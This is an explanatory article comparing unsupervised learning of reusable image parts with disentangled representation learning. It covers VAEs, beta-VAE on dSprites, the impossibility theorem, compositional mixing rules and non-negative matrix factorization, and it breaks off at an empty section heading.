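# Learning reusable parts from images without supervision, and how this differs from disentangled representation learning

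## Parts, features and generative models

Unsupervised part learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives unlabelled images and tries to find the pieces that make them up, such as the letters on a page or the objects that recur across a set of scenes. In disentangled representation learning, a neighbouring field, the program tries to find properties in which images differ as wholes, such as size, position or lighting. People easily confuse the two aims, partly because researchers in both fields use the same kinds of model and call whatever the models learn "features".

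*Hierarchical Compositional Feature Learning* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Liu and colleagues, 2016) starts from the question of whether a model trained only on scanned pages of text, with no alphabet or dictionary, would learn letters as its features. It reports that the leading neural image models of the time did not. Letters seem the natural features to learn because they are the building blocks of the pages. They also allow compression, since a program that has stored the shape of an "e" once can describe every further "e" by its position, which takes far fewer bits than the pixels do. Explaining why the models did not find letters requires a few definitions.

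### Generative models and latent variables

A generative model describes how images arise from unobserved quantities, called latent variables, and can be used to generate new images. For a page of text, the latent variables might record which letter appears where, and they have to be inferred for each page from its pixels. If z denotes the latent variables and x the image, the model consists of a prior p(z), which gives the probability of latent values before any image is observed, and a distribution p(x|z) over images given those values. Inference goes from the image to the posterior p(z|x), the distribution over latent values given that image.

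*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) contrasts generative modelling with discriminative modelling, where a network maps pixels directly to a label. A classifier can work without representing whole letters. For example, it can tell O from Q by the tail alone.

Learning is unsupervised when the training images have no labels. "Feature" is the loosest term in this section and covers anything that a model has learned and uses to describe images, such as a stored patch of pixels, a unit in a neural network or a direction in the space of latent variables.

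An autoencoder consists of two neural networks: an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder that turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between the original image and the copy. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a plain autoencoder gives each image a single code, whereas a variational autoencoder's encoder gives a distribution over latent variables. Unlike a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder also has a prior over these variables, usually a simple Gaussian, so it can easily make a new image by decoding a sample from the prior.

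Training a variational autoencoder means maximising the evidence lower bound, where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with the average E taken over z from q(z|x)

The left-hand term rewards latent values from which the decoder can rebuild the image. The right-hand term penalizes the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. It measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Kingma and Welling show that the bound falls short of log p(x) by exactly the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the true posterior, which is rarely zero. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) states that the encoder is in general incompatible with the decoder, because it is not the conditional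 distribution that the decoder and prior imply. The encoder, a recognition network, estimates all the latent variables of an image in one forward pass, and the estimate may be poor.

Neither term of the variational autoencoder's objective requires the model to represent letters or other parts. The model could do well on pages of text with latent variables that each slightly change thousands of pixels at once.

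### What makes a feature a part

A part is a stored piece of image content that a model can place, repeat and combine with others to build many images. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues wanted features that are "composable, interpretable and causally meaningful", and they built reuse into the model. A feature can have some of these four properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

A part is reusable if one stored feature serves many positions and many images. One can test this by finding where the model stores the feature and counting the placements that use it. In the 2016 model, all images share one set of binary patches, W, but each has its own map of placements, S. Setting the entry of S for patch f, row r and column c to 1 puts the patch at that position. A model that stores one "e" for the top left of the page and another for the bottom right does not have a reusable "e",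 even if it reconstructs images well. A part can also belong to several larger wholes. Jin and Geman (2006), in *Context and Hierarchy in a Probabilistic Image Model*, called their variables "bricks", after Lego, because the same brick can belong to many legitimate configurations.

Composability requires a fixed operation that rebuilds an image from its parts and their placements, and that also produces valid images from combinations that never occurred in training. The idea comes from the study of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle that the meanings of the constituents and the way they are combined determine the meaning of the whole, and that people understand expressions they have never met before. For images, one test is to count the wrong pixels in reconstructions of the training images, and a second is to check whether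 new combinations of parts are legitimate. Letters pass the second test easily because any string of letters is a possible line of type, but the strokes that make up numerals do not. When Jin and Geman sampled from a version of their model that ignored how the pieces were placed relative to one another, the pieces of the numerals fitted together badly. They had to add probabilities for the relative positions, which shows that composability requires a model of how parts go together as well as good parts.

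An interpretable part is one that a person can name on sight. To test this, researchers can show people the feature by itself, without telling them what to expect, and check whether they agree on what it is. The result depends on who is looking, since someone who reads only English would not recognize even a well-formed Georgian letter.

Finally, a part is causally meaningful if switching its variable on adds that piece to the image, switching it off removes the piece, and nothing else changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, gave a procedure for this. They worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. A unit in the generator might be active wherever there is a tree and still not be what produces the tree. So they forced sets of units on and off, and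 used a separate segmentation program to measure how much tree appeared in each version. The average causal effect is

δ = E[tree pixels with the units forced on] − E[tree pixels with the units forced off]

up to a scaling for how common trees are. This δ counts only tree pixels. The "nothing else" clause needs a further measurement, of the changes in the rest of the picture.

Consider how the tests apply to two extreme candidates, a single bright pixel and a stored copy of an entire page. The pixel is as reusable as a part can be, and switching it on has exactly the expected effect, but most new combinations of pixels are noise, and nobody can identify a pixel as anything but a dot. The stored page is readable at a glance but useless for every other page. Letters fall between these extremes, and the compression argument explains why a model might learn them, because building a page from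 pixels requires specifying too many placements and storing every page whole takes too much space.

### Two senses of "causal"

The forcing test can show that a variable is causal within the generator, meaning that changing the variable changes the image. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) treated the generator's computation as a causal graph in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*. They generated two images, copied the values of one group of units from the second computation into the first, and examined the resulting hybrid image. They call an intervention faithful if the original model could still have produced the resulting image. Many interventions are not faithful. For example, forcing a large value onto one unit can saturate the units downstream and leave an artefact.

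A variable can also be causal in the much stronger sense of matching how the image was really made. Causal representation learning aims to find such variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common standard in that field, which requires each learned variable to match one of the variables that generated the data, up to reordering and an invertible change of scale. Kingma and Welling give causal knowledge as a reason to model the generating process, since causal relations carry over to new situations better than correlations do. That benefit depends on having the right process, which a good fit to the images does not guarantee. For example, a model could store the left and right halves of every letter and always paste them side by side. Each half would pass the switching test, and the finished pages would be identical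 to the printer's, even though the printer set whole letters.

It is also hard to say what would count as a check. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that interventions are defined inside a model, while the predictions concern actions in the world, so somebody has to state which action implements which intervention. For a printed page, switching off the variable for one letter could correspond to painting over the letter, or to pulling the piece of type before printing, in which case the neighbouring letters would close up. We can't just choose whichever action agrees with the model, because they prove that if the model's own definition of an intervention decides what counts as carrying it out, no experiment can refute any causal model that fits the observed data.

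Researchers get around this by making test images from parts they chose, so they can compare what the model recovers with the process that produced the images. For photographs and old books, there is usually no record of that process, so a switching test establishes only the weaker sense.

### Three composition rules

How parts combine matters as much as the parts themselves. For example, two shapes can overlap in a strip of four pixels. Shape A covers pixels 1 to 3, all bright. Shape B covers pixels 2 to 4, and its middle pixel is dark. That dark pixel is part of B, like a black stripe in a ribbon.

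| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logical OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Layering, B in front | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layering, A in front | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Where two shapes overlap, adding their pixel values produces a 2, which no binary image can contain. Addition suits quantities that accumulate, such as overlapping lights. Logical OR caps the sum at 1, so a pixel that two shapes share looks the same as a pixel that belongs to one. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues chose OR for their binary images and rejected the addition used in non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method for learning parts.

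Layering with occlusion also needs a mask m that equals 1 where the front shape covers the strip and 0 elsewhere. With B in front, each pixel is m·B + (1 − m)·A. Li and colleagues list a more general decoder that sums the outputs of several sub-decoders, using weights that add up to 1. Weights of 0 or 1 at each pixel produce layering, and fractional weights produce partly transparent shapes.

The rule for combining parts limits which parts a model can find. Suppose the true rule is layering and the strip is 1, 1, 0, 1. A model that combines parts by OR can use shape A here only by treating pixel 3 as noise, because OR never turns a bright pixel dark. Given enough such strips, the model will do better by storing fragments of A.

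### Explaining away

Under OR, the pixel at position 2 is bright exactly when A, B or both are present. Suppose each shape is present with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The probability of a bright pixel is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the probability of A given a bright pixel is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If we also learn that B is present, the probability of A falls back to 0.1, because B's presence is enough to make the pixel bright and the pixel is no longer evidence for A. If we learn instead that B is absent, A must be present.

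Explaining away means that once one cause accounts for the evidence, rival causes become less probable. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) illustrates this with a house that jumps, either because of an earthquake or because a truck has hit it. Both events are rare and either would explain the jump, so there is little reason to suppose that both happened. The causes are independent beforehand, but observing the jump makes them dependent. In a network with many hidden causes, this dependence makes the posterior distribution over the causes very hard to compute.

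A recognition network can miss the tie altogether. The standard variational encoder that Kingma and Welling describe returns a separate mean and spread for each latent variable and no correlations between them. Applied to the two shapes, a method that gets each individual probability right but treats them as independent goes badly wrong on the combinations:

| Given a bright pixel | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both |
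|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Independent, 0.53 each | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

It assigns 22% probability to an impossible case and makes "both" about five times too likely. Training on the evidence lower bound would rule out the impossible case, but the best independent answer would then be that A is certainly present and B has probability 0.1, or the same with the letters swapped. Either answer leaves out the other explanation, which is just as good.

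Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues blamed this weakness for the failure of earlier generative models to learn reusable parts. Errors in inference could harm learning because, if two shapes both get credit for the same pixels, training adjusts both to fit those pixels and the shapes blur into each other. The researchers also blamed the mixing of positive and negative weights, which lets one feature cancel what another adds, so neither has to look like a piece of the image.

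### Stored parts and latent directions

A stored part can be inspected before it appears in any image, because the patch shows what the part will add, apart from pixels that other parts already account for. Seeing the effect of a direction in latent space requires running the decoder. If g is the decoder and z is an image's latent code, a step of size s along direction v changes the image by g(z + s·v) − g(z). Because g is nonlinear, the same step may change different images in different ways.

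In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could work out what a model's latent variables do. They used dSprites, a set of small black-and-white images that vary in shape, rotation, size, and horizontal and vertical position. Fifteen paid participants moved sliders, one per latent variable, until the image matched a target to within 10%. They completed 75% of the tasks when the sliders controlled the five true properties, 51% with a variational autoencoder, and 15% with a plain autoencoder. In a smaller study where people talked through their attempts, one participant identified all five true properties on the first question but could not work out what the plain autoencoder's sliders did. Two of the variational autoencoder's sliders moved the object diagonally.

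The results depended heavily on the form of the test. When Ross and colleagues asked people to judge from example pictures whether a single dial was set to low, medium or high, the scores no longer clearly separated the models. Participants said they matched pictures without trying to understand the dials.

Even the best latent variables in this study did not represent parts. A variable for rotation rotates whatever shape is present, and none of the five stores a piece of an image that a model could use more than once.

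## Disentangled representations and how they differ from parts

The sliders in Ross and colleagues' study controlled images from dSprites, the standard small test case for disentanglement. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) made the images for *β-VAE* to check whether a network could recover the properties used to generate them, and Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published the set in *dSprites* as a "unit test". Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on black, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs once, so there are 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images.

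Researchers call these five properties factors of variation. A disentangled representation is a code in which each coordinate changes with only one factor. For dSprites, one coordinate might change with the shape's size but not when the shape moves or turns. The factors in this dataset are exactly independent, because every size occurs equally often at every position and orientation. Factors in photographs are rarely independent. In a street photo, for example, distant cars are both smaller and higher in the frame.

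### β-VAE and the pressure towards independence

Higgins and colleagues added a single number, β, to the evidence lower bound that trains a variational autoencoder:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term still rewards good reconstructions, and the second penalizes departures from the prior, here a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. An encoder could avoid this penalty by returning the prior for every image, but then the code would contain no information about the image. Encoding information therefore increases the penalty, and β sets the penalty's weight. With β = 1 the model is an ordinary variational autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues used β = 4 on dSprites.

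The penalty does two jobs, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) show in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Averaged over all images, it equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much information the code contains about the image. The term q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. Raising β therefore pushes the model to store less about each image and to make the code's coordinates more independent across the data set.

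Higgins and colleagues expected this to separate the factors because a model with limited capacity should not store the same information twice. Two coordinates that both depend on size will usually be correlated and partly redundant, but there is no redundancy if the factors are independent and each has its own coordinate. The reconstructions are blurry, however, because the model drops details that affect few pixels.

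In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) studied which information a model keeps when its capacity is limited. They gave a simplified model the true dSprites factors, limited the total information it could pass to the decoder, and slowly raised the limit. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), only position was correct in the reconstructions. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes almost every edge pixel wrong. In a second test, with a blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary variational autoencoder spread the two factors over four coordinates, while a model with β = 150 used two.

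Separating independent factors gives independent coordinates, but coordinates can be independent without corresponding to separate factors. Higgins and colleagues therefore did not use correlation between coordinates to measure success.

### Scoring a code

Their score works as follows:

1. Choose one factor at random, say size.
2. Generate pairs of images that have the same size and differ at random in everything else.
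3. Encode both images of each pair and take the absolute difference in every coordinate.
4. Average these differences over the pairs.
5. Train a linear classifier to tell from the averages which factor the pairs shared. Its accuracy on new batches is the score.

If one coordinate follows size alone, its average difference will be close to zero whenever the pairs share a size, so the classifier can easily identify size as the shared factor. If the code instead had one coordinate for the sum of horizontal and vertical position and another for their difference, pairs that shared a horizontal position would have the same average differences as pairs that shared a vertical one, and the classifier could only tell them apart by chance.

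On dSprites, β-VAE scored 99.23%, compared with 61.58% for the ordinary variational autoencoder and 45.75% for raw pixels. Principal component analysis, a linear method that finds uncorrelated directions, scored 84.9%. Higgins and colleagues note that these directions do not in general line up with the factors, so a score in the eighties is weak evidence of disentanglement.

Despite the 99% result, the trained model used one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, but two for rotation, which seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the angle. The meaning of the rotation coordinates also depended on the shape. They went through one cycle per full turn for the heart, two for the ellipse and four for the square, because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

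The mutual information gap, another common score, is lower when two coordinates both encode a factor such as rotation, which the classifier-based score does not penalize. To compute the gap, researchers measure how much information each coordinate has about a factor, subtract the second-highest value from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. They then average the results over all factors. Locatello and colleagues tested seven scores in 2020 and found that they sometimes differ on which representations count as disentangled.

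### Why images alone cannot settle the matter

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can learn disentangled representations from unlabelled images without inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some solutions over others.

Suppose a model has a latent variable z₁ for size and another, z₂, for horizontal position, both independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

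u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent. So the pair (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). A second decoder can compute z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and then draw the image as before. Both models produce the same images with the same probabilities, so even with unlimited images we could not tell which model is right. In the first model, each variable controls one property, but in the second, raising u₁ by 1 changes both size and position by about 0.71.

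The theorem covers any prior whose coordinates are independent and have a probability density, not only Gaussians, which look the same from every angle. For any such prior, infinitely many one-to-one maps f leave the distribution of z unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. For a uniform distribution on a square, for example, one such map stretches each coordinate into a Gaussian, rotates the result, and squeezes it back into the square. Locatello and colleagues point out a similar 1999 result in nonlinear independent component analysis, the study of how to recover independent signals from mixtures of them.

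β-VAE's success on dSprites must therefore depend on something besides independence. Burgess and colleagues propose that the encoder breaks the tie, because it cannot represent correlations between the coordinates. Since the decoder needs position more precisely than size, the two call for different amounts of precision. Suppose that, given an image, the true posterior has variance 0.01 for position and 0.25 for size. With one coordinate for each, the encoder can match the posterior exactly. After a 45-degree turn the uncertainty forms a slanted ellipse, which the encoder cannot match. For a linear decoder, the best it can do falls short of the ideal by

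log[(a + b) / (2√(ab))]

where a and b are the two variances. Here that comes to log 2.6, or about 0.96 nats per image, so training favours the aligned code. But when a equals b, the loss is zero.

Horizontal and vertical position matter about equally, so this pressure can't do much to separate them. The positions in the images fill a square, which makes aligned coordinates more likely, according to a comment in Google's *dsprites reloading example* (2017), a program that demonstrates the data set. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, in which the two coordinates are no longer independent, because a point at the far left can only be at middle height. If the positions had filled a suitable round Gaussian cloud, their distribution wouldn't favor aligned coordinates.

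The spacing of the images matters too. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) had already listed continuity of the data among the conditions for learning disentangled factors. Higgins and colleagues spaced the sizes, angles and positions closely enough that neighbouring images barely differ, and their preliminary tests suggested that denser spacing improves disentanglement. So dSprites is a fair test of whether a method can work at all, but it tends to overstate how well the method would do on other data.

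### The 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment to see how often the methods work in practice. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder designed for disentanglement, including β-VAE, on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength, for a total of 12,600 models. A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training, so models that differ only in seed are repeat runs of the same setup.

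On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. Users could not reliably recognise the lucky runs from any quantity calculated without labels, such as reconstruction error or the evidence lower bound. Settings also transferred poorly. When the researchers chose a setting on one data set and used it on another, with the same disentanglement score, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in only 59.3% of trials.

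The penalties for dependence made random samples from the encoder's distributions less correlated. However, researchers normally use the means of those distributions as the code, and for most of the methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew.

Advocates of disentanglement had also promised that it would let later programs learn from fewer examples. To check this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code, and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. They cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their models were well disentangled and they tried only one kind of task. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) cites other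 studies in which disentanglement helped with fairness and with abstract visual reasoning. An extended version of the experiment, with more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, led to the same main conclusions.

### Work since the theorem

Many later methods supply the missing assumptions explicitly. In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images*, Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov (2024) trained a network on pairs of images that match in all but one property. The network encodes each property as a separate vector, swaps the two images' vectors for the property that differs, and has to turn each image into the other. If the size vector also contained some information about position, then swapping only the position vectors would leave traces of the old position in the size vector, and the reconstruction would be wrong. This is weak supervision, since someone has to know which property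 differs.

In *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, Cunningham (2026) gives up the idea of one generative model for the whole data set. The method, Riemannian ICA, needs the probability density of the data and a metric, a rule for measuring distances that can vary from place to place. A trained encoder can provide the metric, with two nearby images counted as far apart if their codes are far apart. The method then searches for independent directions around a single data point.

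If two variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum of one term for each, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Cunningham uses this as a local test. He draws the shortest paths out from the chosen point, treats them as coordinate axes, and turns the axes until all the mixed second derivatives at that point vanish. The calculation amounts to finding the eigenvectors of

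D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric

where ρ is the density measured with the metric's own notion of volume, and Ric, the Ricci curvature, corrects for the bending of the space. The directions are unique, up to sign and order, if the eigenvalues all differ. For the round Gaussian in ordinary flat space, D is minus the identity matrix, all eigenvalues are equal, and every rotation is as good as any other. So the old ambiguity is still there, and in other cases the density and the chosen metric resolve it.

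Cunningham tested the method on artificial data with about 32 known sources, on a sphere, a torus, a hyperbolic space and a space of matrices. The recovered sources had a correlation of 1.00 with the true ones, whichever coordinates he used to write down the data. A standard linear method ranged from 0.38 to 0.99 depending on those coordinates. But he generated the data with the same local geometry that the method assumes and gave the method the true metric and density, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show whether the method works on images. For typical trained encoders, the calculation takes too much computation because it requires third derivatives of the whole network. It also fails when samples lie so far from the chosen point that the shortest paths are no longer unique.

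### One line of text, two codes

None of this work requires the model to store a piece of an image. Suppose a printer sets "the tree" in upright 12-point type, with ink at 80% of full black. A factor code could record the font size, slant and ink level, but would leave out which letter goes where, which a part code would record.

| Line | Factor code: size, slant, ink | Part code: letter and column |
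|---|---|---|
| the tree | 12, 0°, 0.8 | t 0, h 10, e 20, t 40, r 50, e 60, e 70 |
| the | 12, 0°, 0.8 | t 0, h 10, e 20 |
| the tree, slanted | 12, 10°, 0.8 | the same letters and columns, with slanted patches |

Neither code alone is enough to redraw the page. The factor code is the same for any text in that type, so it doesn't distinguish "the tree" from "the". The part code gives the words, but if the model stores only upright letters, it can't represent the slanted line without storing a second alphabet.

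The factor code has three numbers however long the line is, while the part code has seven entries for "the tree" and three for "the". A fixed code could represent the letters with one coordinate for each letter position, but a line with more letters than the longest training line would not fit. Nothing in the code itself would make the decoder use one stored "e" for both the third letter and the last, so it might learn to draw "e" separately for each position.

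A letter has a location, so it can occur twice, whereas slant applies to the whole line. Shuffling the list of letter placements also leaves the page unchanged, at least when the letters do not overlap. But swapping the size and slant coordinates in the factor code would turn 12-point type with no slant into zero-point type with a slant of 12 degrees.

A method such as β-VAE uses independence to identify factors, but repetition is a better clue to parts such as letters. Letters in English are far from independent. A "q" nearly always has a "u" after it, so a model trained to find independent variables would have a reason to merge the two into a single "qu". The model would then store the shape of "u" twice, because "u" also follows many other letters. A part model may still assume that parts are placed independently to keep the mathematics simple, but its samples would then look like random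 strings of letters, even if every letter was well formed.

The impossibility theorem doesn't transfer directly to parts either, because it concerns variables with a probability density, and a placement is either on or off. Rotating the axes would produce values like 0.71, which no switch can have. Some ambiguity can still remain. Suppose two switches, A and B, are independent and each on half the time, and we replace A with a switch that is on when exactly one of the original two is on. The new switch is independent of B, so the new pair fits the same prior equally well. This no longer works if A and B are each on only a tenth of the time, because the new switch is then on with probability 0.9 when B is on and 0.1 when B is off. This doesn't prove that rare parts are always recoverable, and the positive theorems for part models need further assumptions about how the parts form an image.

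### Different rules for recombination

A line of type has one slant but can contain any selection of letters. Jung, Lee and Hong (2025), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*, based a training method on this difference. Their encoder represents each image as K latent vectors. During training, they mix the vectors of two images and decode the mixture into a new image.

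For attributes, the paper's term for properties of the whole scene, the mixture takes vector 1 from either image, vector 2 from either image, and so on, so it always has exactly one value for each attribute. The paper's example is a face, which has one nose, so a mixture that took the noses of both faces would be invalid. For objects, the mixture may take any K of the 2K vectors, because an object from one scene can appear with any objects from another. With K = 4, the attribute rule allows 2⁴ = 16 mixtures of two images, and the object rule allows 70.

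Two penalties then train the encoder. One uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to assess whether the mixed image looks realistic. The other encodes the mixed image again and checks that the result is closer to the mixture that produced it than to the codes of other images. Without this check, the decoder could produce a realistic image unrelated to the mixture. Neither penalty distinguishes attributes from objects, so the mixing rule has to do so.

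In the most telling experiment, Jung and colleagues swapped the rules. They used Shapes3D, an artificial data set with six factors, and CLEVR, whose scenes each contain several simple objects. DCI, a score between 0 and 1, is high when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. The other two columns show how often a classifier correctly predicted an object's shape or colour from its vector.

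| Mixing rule in training | DCI on Shapes3D | Object shape on CLEVR | Object colour on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute rule | 0.887 | 65.24% | 80.52% |
| Object rule | 0.127 | 87.04% | 93.93% |

Each rule worked on its own kind of data and did much worse on the other. The mixed images showed that only the model trained with the object rule could swap one object at a time. Swapping a vector in the other model changed several objects at once.

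Averaged over ten runs, the method had the highest DCI of those compared on three attribute data sets: 0.837 on Shapes3D, 0.458 on MPI3D (images of a robotic arm) and 0.365 on Cars3D. The best earlier scores were 0.723, 0.337 and 0.271. Attribute disentanglement had therefore improved by 2025, but it was still far from complete outside the simplest images. On object tests, the method performed about as well as specialised systems. Every training image in CLEVR-Easy has two or three objects, but the method could also produce scenes with one or four by removing an object's vector or filling an empty one.

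They then made CLEVR-Style, which redraws CLEVR scenes in four artistic styles, and trained a model with one vector under the attribute rule and the rest under the object rule. When they transferred the style vector between two images with the same objects in different styles, the result had the right style 96.5% of the time. Two systems designed for objects scored 9.5% and 12.2%, and one designed for attributes scored 0.9%. Scores can fall below the 25% expected from random guessing because the two images always differ in style, so a transfer that changes nothing is always wrong. Object shape could be read correctly 83.56% of the time, against 85.02% for the better object system, so handling both objects and attributes reduced this accuracy only slightly.

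This is good evidence that attributes and objects need different assumptions. It is weaker evidence that the model discovers which is which, because the researchers chose the rule and how many vectors it applied to. They also used different encoder designs for attributes and objects, so swapping the rules on a single data set is a cleaner test than comparing results across data sets. Each object vector is a slot that holds one object from one image, rather than a stored part. The model has no list of object types, and so no shared entry for two red cubes.

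### Cases that test the contrast

The β-VAE that scored 99% on dSprites is a disentangled model with no parts. Its decoder can draw a heart at any of the 1,024 positions, but no setting of its ten coordinates represents two hearts, because the code has only one horizontal and one vertical position. A fixed code like this is unsuited to Multi-dSprites, a later dataset with several shapes in each image.

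The difference between properties and parts is harder to see with chairs. Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAE on pictures of chairs, and it learned one coordinate for leg style. By changing that coordinate, they produced an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination that did not occur in the training images. The model recombines properties, one of which concerns a piece of the chair, so the result looks very much like a part taken from one chair and attached to another. The coordinate only selects one base for the one chair in the picture. It cannot add a second base or place the base elsewhere in the image, and the model stores no separate base that could be inspected.

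Conversely, a model can have good parts and an entangled code. Imagine a program that stores a separate patch for every combination of shape, size and orientation in dSprites. It needs 3 × 6 × 40 = 720 patches, and by placing each at 32 × 32 positions it can rebuild the whole dataset, apart from rounding at the pixel grid. Every patch is reusable, a person can name it on sight, and switching it on adds exactly that shape. But the patch number mixes three factors, so nothing in the program connects a small upright heart with a large tilted one, and a heart of a seventh size would require new patches. The 2016 model of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues has a milder form of this limit, because it can shift its patches but not rotate or enlarge them.

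A system can also combine the two approaches. For scenes with several objects, Korchemnyi and colleagues used Slot Attention, a method that divides an image among slots, to find the objects. A second module then separated the properties of a chosen object, so a user could change its colour without changing the rest of the scene. Because this module handles one object at a time, "size" and "colour" again have one value each, and a fixed code can represent them.

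Some definitions of disentanglement are broad enough to include parts. In 2019 Locatello and colleagues gave "content + position of objects" as an example of factors, and they allow a factor to occupy a group of coordinates. Jung and colleagues use "disentanglement" for both attributes and objects. Under these definitions, a model that gives each letter on a page its own variables is disentangled, and part learning is a branch of the same field. Cunningham's definition instead requires only that the coordinates be independent. Both codes in the rotated Gaussian example would satisfy it, although one mixes size with position. A correct part code for English would fail because letters in English are correlated.

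Researchers have to measure success the same way whichever word they use. The mutual information gap compares fixed coordinates with fixed factors, so it can't be applied directly to a list whose length and order can change. Before Jung and colleagues could test what their model encoded about an object, they had to match each vector to an object in the image. They did this by exchanging the vector and seeing which region changed.

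## Parts of faces and bodies

In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung reported that a simple method, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), comes close to learning the parts of a face, such as eyes, noses and mouths, from photographs alone. It needs no neural network, and each feature it learns is a small image that people can look at.

### Adding without subtracting

NMF starts from a table V of brightness values, with one row per pixel and one column per image. It looks for two smaller tables, W and H, such that

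V ≈ WH, with every entry of W and H zero or positive

Each column of W is a feature with as many pixels as each image. Each column of H gives the weights of all the features in one image. The composition rule is addition, so each image is approximately a weighted sum of the features.

Suppose a "face" has only four pixels, two for the eyes and two for the mouth:

| Image | Eye | Eye | Mouth | Mouth | Weight of eyes | Weight of mouth |
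|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The features (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) rebuild all three images exactly with the weights shown. A method that allows negative numbers could use (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) instead. Image A is then half the first plus half the second, B is half the first minus half the second, and C is 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. These features also rebuild the images exactly, but neither one is a pair of eyes or a mouth.

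Without subtraction, no feature can remove what another adds to an image, so a feature that includes the mouth is no use for rebuilding image A. Features work better when they contain only pixels that tend to be bright together, and in a face these are often neighbours.

To find W and H, the program starts with random positive numbers and repeatedly rescales them. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed two sets of update rules, one for squared error and one for a version of the KL divergence, and proved that neither ever makes its error worse. The rules for squared error are

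H ← H ⊗ (WᵀV) ⊘ (WᵀWH)

W ← W ⊗ (VHᵀ) ⊘ (WHHᵀ)

where ⊗ and ⊘ multiply and divide entry by entry. In the rule for H, the numerator compares each feature with the real image and the denominator compares it with the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too faint where the feature lies, the ratio is above 1 and the weight rises. No entry can become negative, because the rules only ever multiply by numbers that are zero or positive.

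If the features are correct and both weights for image C start at 1, the reconstruction is (1, 1, 1, 1). For the eyes, the numerator is 2 + 2 = 4 and the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so the weight becomes 2. For the mouth, the numerator and denominator are both 2, so the weight stays at 1. Both weights are correct after one update. Learning the features takes longer. If the weights of all three images are correct but the first eye pixel has the value 1 in both features, one update of W changes these values to 0.71 in the eye feature and 0.50 in the mouth feature. The next update changes them to 0.78 and 0.41, and they continue to move toward 1 and 0.

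### What the method found in faces

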